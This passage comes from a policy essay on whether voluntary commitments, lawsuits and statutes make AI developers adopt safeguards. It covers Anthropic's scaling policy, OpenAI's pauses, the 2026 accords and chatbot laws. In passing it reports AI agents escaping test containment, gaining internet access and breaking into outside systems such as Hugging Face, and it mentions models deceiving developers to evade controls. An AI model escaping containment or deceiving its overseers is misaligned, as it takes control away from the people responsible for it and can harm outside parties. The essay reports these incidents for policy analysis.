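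Business customers can see and demand more. A hospital or bank has to answer for the software it uses, so it may insist on safeguards in its contract, which turns a voluntary rule into one that a court can enforce. But not every business wants such safeguards, and the Center for American Progress found that suppliers have often let businesses leave filters off.

An insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse coverage. But insurers need years of loss data to set a sensible price, and AI agents have not been in wide use for long. Investors can apply similar pressure once they know the risk. Duball notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

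A company's own staff are often the only people who can see that it has broken an internal rule. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report possible violations of its safety policy. A March 2026 update added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). Reporting helps only if managers respond, and the account of ignored concerns at OpenAI suggests that they don't always do so.

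These pressures are real, but they depend on someone noticing a problem and being able to penalize the company for it. They are therefore likely to protect customers better than non-customers, and to correct visible faults better than hidden ones.

### The White House promises of 2023

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how much public evidence there was that the companies had kept these commitments.

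The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The indicators for protecting model weights were cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had kept the promise, and 0 otherwise.

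The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most capable models, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the others without saying so and score zero on them. It might have good reason not to describe its security in detail, since that would help a thief. The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers relied on the companies' own statements rather than leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Wang and colleagues therefore can't say how many promises the companies broke.

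The 17% result for protecting weights is also partly a fault in the agreement, because some signatories mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to guard. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points for protecting weights, averaging just over half marks. That is much better than 17%, but five of the richest and most closely watched companies in the industry still documented only about half of what they had promised.

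The study can't show what the promises changed, either, because a company that already tested its models before 2023 scored the same as one that started because of the agreement. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show success, fit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public check whether companies keep them. Companies might, for example, publish a report six months after signing.

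### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also set its own safety rules and publish them, as Anthropic did in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, if a model passed a stated level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't introduce them in time, it would pause development and release.

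The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company switched on in May 2025. Outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would have built the filters anyway, but a published rule with a clear trigger gave people inside the company who wanted them a strong argument. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

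On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

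Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it would need for future models might be impossible for one company to provide. In a report, the research organisation RAND calls the level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund describe the main justification as a collective action problem, like the two-company game but with more players. If Anthropic stopped to add safeguards and its competitors didn't, it would fall behind, and less careful developers might take the lead. They also report that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict rule can make a company's judgement less honest when the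 company itself decides whether the rule applies.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Protection of weights from state-backed thieves | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
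| Plans for future safeguards | Escalating levels, mostly undefined | A public list of non-binding goals |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to pass the same threshold. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think dropping the promise and explaining why was better than keeping it and using the footnote.

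They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps new regulation, probably more than one that publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and then releases the model anyway. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and version 3.0 required outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

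The new policy commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards work better, if the cost is comparable. Promising to match a rival is a sensible strategy in a repeated game, but the starting point matters. Under the old policy, Anthropic started by committing to strong future safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new approach, each could wait for another to strengthen its safeguards first.

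Anthropic has revised the policy three times since then. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. That is a modest improvement on self-assessment. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

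Earlier revisions had also brought the rules closer to what the company was doing. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it switched on the stricter safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. Each change may have been reasonable, and Anthropic published them all, but a company can't amend a statute when compliance becomes difficult.

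### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

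These pauses suggest that companies can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI appears to have stopped voluntarily, somewhat to its own disadvantage, while its rivals carried on. The September pause also led to lasting changes in how OpenAI contains its models.

However, circumstances made both pauses easier. The August pause came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's reputation was already suffering and another accident would have been very damaging. The September pause lasted only 11 days, and the company still released a new flagship model in mid-November. Both pauses also came after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's abandoned promise was to pause before a foreseeable danger caused any harm, and for as long as the safeguards took to build. No leading developer is known to have done that while its competitors continued.

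### The agreements of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety agreement at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, because both articles describe the same six companies agreeing to the same four points on the same day.

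The agreement covers companies that train and deploy the most capable models, and has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

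Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It creates no legal requirements, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. He didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which is better placed to act when a company breaks a public promise.

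In early December, the White House's AI task force added deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies must set up their internal teams and find outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and establish the internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

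There is no record of compliance yet, because both deadlines were still ahead when the task force announced them. The record will be hard to interpret, because some companies already did part of what the agreement requires. Anthropic, for example, had an officer responsible for its scaling policy and a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures, so it could meet some of the requirements by renaming what it has. Meta would be a more informative case, since Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits in its main policy statement. If Meta hires a serious auditor by the deadline, the agreement will probably have changed the company's behavior.

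This agreement meets the recommendations of Wang and colleagues better than the 2023 one did. Anyone can ask whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, and the dates make it clear when to ask. The agreement is much weaker on what the controls should achieve. According to Mascellino, the auditors report to the board, so the public may never learn what they find.

The former regulator Tom Wheeler's main criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) is that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Suppose a developer's control is to check one agent session in every 10,000. If its internal team confirms that it does so, the auditor agrees and the board receives both reports, the company has completed all four layers while leaving nearly every session unexamined.

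Audits would still have some value. In Anthropic's break-ins, the company believed its tests had no internet access, and an auditor who tried the connection would have found that they did. The agreement could therefore help when a company fails to carry out its own safety plans, but it does much less when those plans are too weak. For the agreement to grow into an industry standard, as the Cato Institute hopes, the companies or somebody else would have to strengthen weak plans.

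Two more agreements followed within ten weeks:

| Agreement | Signatories | Main promises | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | 31 December and 31 January |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents | None |
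| Dumfries House Principles, December | Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Ten principles, including human control and models that are safe and honest by design | None reported |

The Paris Call starts from the same problem as the two-company game. Its text says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026; Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). But the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

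The Dumfries House Principles came from a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they are binding. Anthropic and OpenAI have now signed all three agreements, but no Chinese developer signed the White House accord. More signatures from the same few companies do little about competitors that might undercut them.

### What happened in the chemical industry

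Other industries have tested self-regulation for longer. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Five years later, the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

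*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with other US chemical companies. Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to be members. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. A heavily polluting company could join and benefit from the programme's good reputation, and nothing in the programme forced it to pollute less.

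The programme did better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership reduced them. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's plant and injures its workers, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

AI companies' behaviour fits the same pattern. OpenAI tightened its containment after its agents embarrassed it. Anthropic kept the filters it could afford but gave up its promise to provide more expensive protection against states stealing its model weights, although outsiders would bear much of the harm if stolen weights were misused. If the pattern holds, companies will mostly keep voluntary rules that prevent harm to themselves and neglect those that mainly protect other people.

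King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect because federal law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined. Wang and colleagues had no such figures and had to rely on what each company chose to publish. If the six companies that signed the White House accord followed Wang and colleagues' advice to report after six months, the first reports would appear at the end of March 2027.

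## Can existing law do the job, and what do new laws add?

In the two-company game, a company adopts a costly safeguard only if the expected penalty for leaving it out is large enough. Either a new statute or existing law can create that penalty. The California Attorney General issued two legal advisories reminding businesses that develop, sell or use AI of their obligations under state law. Courts can order compensation or changes to a product even if no statute mentions chatbots.

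### What a claimant must prove

US law offers several routes, and the details vary between states.

| Legal route | Who usually sues | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | An injured person or their family | The company owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused an injury |
| Product liability | An injured person or their family | The product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the defect caused an injury |
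| Consumer protection | An attorney general or agency, and sometimes customers | The company misled people about something important to them, or treated them unfairly |
| Public nuisance | Usually an attorney general or a city | The company substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole community shares |

American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

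*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of the injury it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would remove a 5% chance of a $50 million injury. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so leaving the safeguard out is negligent.

In many states, someone who claims a design is defective must similarly show that the company could reasonably have used a safer one. Research on safeguards is therefore useful as evidence. Figueira and colleagues built a working chatbot with an age gate, which makes it harder for a company to argue in court that an age gate was impractical.

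An attorney general who accuses a company of deception generally doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt, just that the company's statement was likely to mislead people. Attorneys general can therefore use consumer protection law before anyone is injured.

Claimants often combine these routes. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and breach of a consumer law with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* alleges that the company ignored repeated expert warnings while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

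### The deaths of minors and the problem of causation

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This was an important early win for claimants, because software companies often argue that they provide a service or publish speech, and product liability doesn't easily cover either.

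According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, which never reached a jury. No court has therefore decided whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death, and other families will have to argue the point again.

Causation will often be hard to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 vulnerable teenagers would die by suicide in a year without a certain chatbot, and 15 would with it. The chatbot causes 5 of the 15 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is one in three. A civil claimant usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, so on the statistics alone, all 15 families would lose.

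More generally, if a product multiplies a risk by *r*, the share of cases it causes is

(*r* − 1) / *r*,

which is more than one half only when *r* is above 2. A product can cause a good many deaths without doubling the risk. Chat logs may tip the balance in a particular case, for example if a chatbot encouraged a user's plan, but a company whose product does diffuse harm to many people may never pay for it.

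The lawsuits seem to have influenced Character.AI. CNN reports that after families sued, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. It also faced other growing pressures, including a law on companion chatbots that California's governor signed about two weeks before the company announced the age limit. Even if the lawsuits were the main cause, the limit took effect 21 months after Setzer died.

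### A defendant that cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, listing assets of $50 million to $100 million. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

Computing costs as well as lawsuits contributed to the company's ruin. According to its chief executive's declaration, as cited in Bot Mutiny, the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal costs.

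But the bankruptcy does show what can happen to people with claims against a young AI company. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that Character.AI published, explains that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, the buyer usually gets the product without the seller's old debts. People who say the product injured them have to seek payment from the proceeds, generally after any secured lenders and alongside other unsecured creditors. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October didn't explain how the court would treat the lawsuits.

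According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain of its legal claims, for $20 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around 31 December.

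The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens deterrence. If the company in the earlier example has only $10 million, it can't pay more than that for a $50 million injury. Its expected payment is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, which is half the cost of the safeguard. Leaving the safeguard out is still negligent, but it now costs the company less than installing it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Requiring companies to carry insurance could reduce the problem, but that would normally take legislation.

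State officials can still use existing law during a bankruptcy. In October, a coalition of attorneys general told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a filing from 39 states and the District of Columbia, and argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data. Character.AI says the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

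Smirks and Pangs has also promised to keep the platform's safety standards, but it could later drop a voluntary safeguard. California's chatbot law, however, applies to whoever operates the platform in California.

### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI can pay far more than Character.AI and has said far more in public about safety. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped.

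The suit has two legal grounds. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading. The state also argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond cases such as blocked roads and pollution. A California appeals court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker.

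The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and it has named two OpenAI entities. The company has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the penalty could reach $5 billion. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants this way, with each misleading communication counted separately.

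In the suit, California is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The best argument that existing law can do the job is that a judge could in principle order deployment-level measures, such as isolated tests and better monitoring, without waiting for a new statute.

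However, California sued four months after the break-in and has yet to prove its allegations, and a final judgment could take years. The state says OpenAI resisted its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If the state's allegations are true, investigators had to press OpenAI for basic facts that a reporting law could have required it to send them.

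OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published investigations and stronger safeguards. The first point doesn't address the charge of deception, but lawsuits do have a related weakness, since a court order would bind OpenAI and leave its competitors free to test as they like.

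### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop all five competitors from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). As of the following day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports.

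The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as California, but unlike an attorney general, who can sue for the public, they must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. They argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case has some chance.

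They must also persuade a judge that building a more capable model is unlawful or unfair, although no statute bans it. Their evidence is largely what the companies have said and done. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' warnings and lists agents' intrusions into outside systems. Bot Mutiny notes that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors.

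In a filing to investors cited in the complaint, Anthropic reportedly warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. If so, even the richest developer couldn't pay full compensation for the worst accidents, and liability law alone can't give it enough reason to prevent them.

That favours stopping some activities in advance, but not necessarily by order of a state judge. The court would have to decide which models count as new, how long the halt should last and what evidence would end it. A legislature or a specialised agency is better placed to gather evidence on these questions and revise the answers. The court would also have no power over foreign developers that don't do business in California.

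Existing law can also discourage companies from slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports on a suit in which AI users from two states argue that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow development together. The same companies also face claims that they are developing AI too fast. Whatever the merits of either suit, antitrust law can make companies wary of the agreements that would get them out of the two-company game. A statute avoids this problem because companies can obey it without agreeing with each other.

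### What new statutes add for chatbot users

California's SB 243 and Washington's HB 2225 regulate companion chatbots by setting duties in advance, so a company can violate these laws even if no one has died.

| Subject | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Required if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | At the start and at least every three hours |
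| Reminders for known minors | At least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | At least every hour |
| Sexual content and minors | Reasonable measures against explicit images and suggestions of sexual conduct | Reasonable measures against explicit or suggestive content |
| Emotional manipulation of minors | No specific rule | Reasonable measures against techniques such as guilt when a child tries to leave |
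| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A published protocol, which must also cover eating disorders |
| Reporting | Yearly reports to the state from 1 July 2027 | Yearly publication of the number of crisis referrals |
| Enforcement | Injured users can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general and injured consumers can sue under the Consumer Protection Act |

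A company could do almost everything in this table voluntarily. The notices, reminders and referrals are interface-level measures, and the protocols are policy-level measures. Neither law requires a company to retrain its model, though retraining may be the easiest way to stop a chatbot from making children feel guilty about leaving. The laws add a requirement that all competitors adopt the same measures.

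This matters most for safeguards that lose a company users. If one companion app stops begging teenagers to stay, some may move to an app that still does. When Washington's law takes effect, the companies behind both apps will have the same duty.

The statutes also make some lawsuits easier. Under SB 243, a claimant must still have suffered an injury from the violation. But a family whose child saw no crisis referral wouldn't have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have provided one, because the statute already requires it.

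### What new statutes add for frontier developers

The laws on the most capable models rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) and the EU AI Act have broadly similar aims but give officials very different powers.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
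| Main target | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar large developers | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, reduce systemic risks and protect the weights |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
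| Official access | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | A new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission can demand documents and test models itself |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

SB 53 turns a voluntary framework into a legal duty, so a large developer that ignores its own published rules can be fined even if no one is hurt. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. The summaries of internal use cover models that have not been released to the public.

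But the company still writes the framework. SB 53 lets a developer change it if the developer publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause even if the statute had covered that promise from the start. The fines are also modest. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation.

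The EU has stronger tools. The Commission can test a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk or even withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. These powers address the main weakness of the White House accord, under which companies set the scope of their own oversight. The accord asks for an outside auditor, though, and SB 53 doesn't, so a voluntary agreement can go further than a statute on a particular point.

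Precisely worded duties can also fail to cover new kinds of accident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such deception and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met those conditions. The Unfair Competition Law is vague enough to cover conduct that nobody foresaw, which is a good reason to keep it alongside the newer statutes.

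The economist Steven Shavell reached a similar conclusion in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability works well when companies know more than regulators about their risks, and regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, because developers know the most about their models, the worst accidents would exceed their assets, and diffuse harm is hard to trace to them. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports using both liability and regulation.

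### The case against new laws

Legislation can be slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models more than five years later. In November 2025, it proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. California passed SB 53 and SB 243 much faster, but those laws require much less.

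A more serious objection is that a statute can lock in a bad design. California and Washington have ordered reminders at set intervals, although the evidence that they protect anyone is weak. If a good trial found that an hourly reminder distressed isolated teenagers, a company acting voluntarily could remove it the same day, but a company in Washington would have to keep it until the legislature changed the law. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating the aim and letting a regulator revise the method, or by exempting companies running an approved trial. The crisis protocols are already more flexible, since the company decides how to detect danger and what to say.

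Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. If lawyers, records and reports cost $500,000 a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half of revenue for one that earns $1 million. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small developers most of this burden. SB 243 has no such threshold because a small companion app can harm a child as badly as a large one.

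Finally, users may leave the services that obey. The United Kingdom began requiring pornography sites to check ages in July 2025, and researchers at New York University found that the checks drove users towards less protected services. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) found the same pattern under similar laws in US states. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48% and those for VPNs rose by 24%. These figures don't show how many people switched, and some who stopped searching for the first site may have given up altogether. But a chatbot law could plausibly have the same effect, especially since teenagers can run some open-weight models without any company's permission.

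Displacement doesn't necessarily defeat a law. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk for users who stay, and users who leave for an unprotected service face twice their original risk. If *m* is the share who leave, total harm compared with before is

0.5(1 − *m*) + 2*m*,

which is less than 1 as long as *m* is below one third. These figures are invented, but they show what researchers would need to measure: how many users move, and how much more dangerous their new service is. The same objection usually applies with more force to voluntary safeguards, which mainstream rivals may not have adopted.

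### Have these laws reduced harm?

No published study appears to show that any of these five laws reduced injuries, attacks or accidents, and it is too early to expect one. The two California laws have been in force for 11 months, and companies don't have to send their first reports under SB 243 until July 2027. The laws in Washington and New York haven't taken effect.

Even later, their effects will be hard to isolate because companies often find it simpler to use one design everywhere. Researchers could compare Washington with a state that has no chatbot law, before and after January 2027. But if companies give teenagers in both states the hourly reminder, the comparison will show no difference even if the law has worked.

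There is better evidence for an older kind of friction, child-resistant packaging, which the United States began requiring for most oral prescription medicines in the 1970s. Rodgers (1996), in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, estimated that the rule cut deaths from these medicines among children under five by up to 45%. This small, legally required design change probably saved hundreds of lives without making the medicine itself any safer. The cap works because a small child can't open it, whereas a chatbot user can dismiss an on-screen reminder with a tap and keep chatting. Age limits and restrictions on what a chatbot can do with minors are therefore more like the cap than most of the notices legislators have required.
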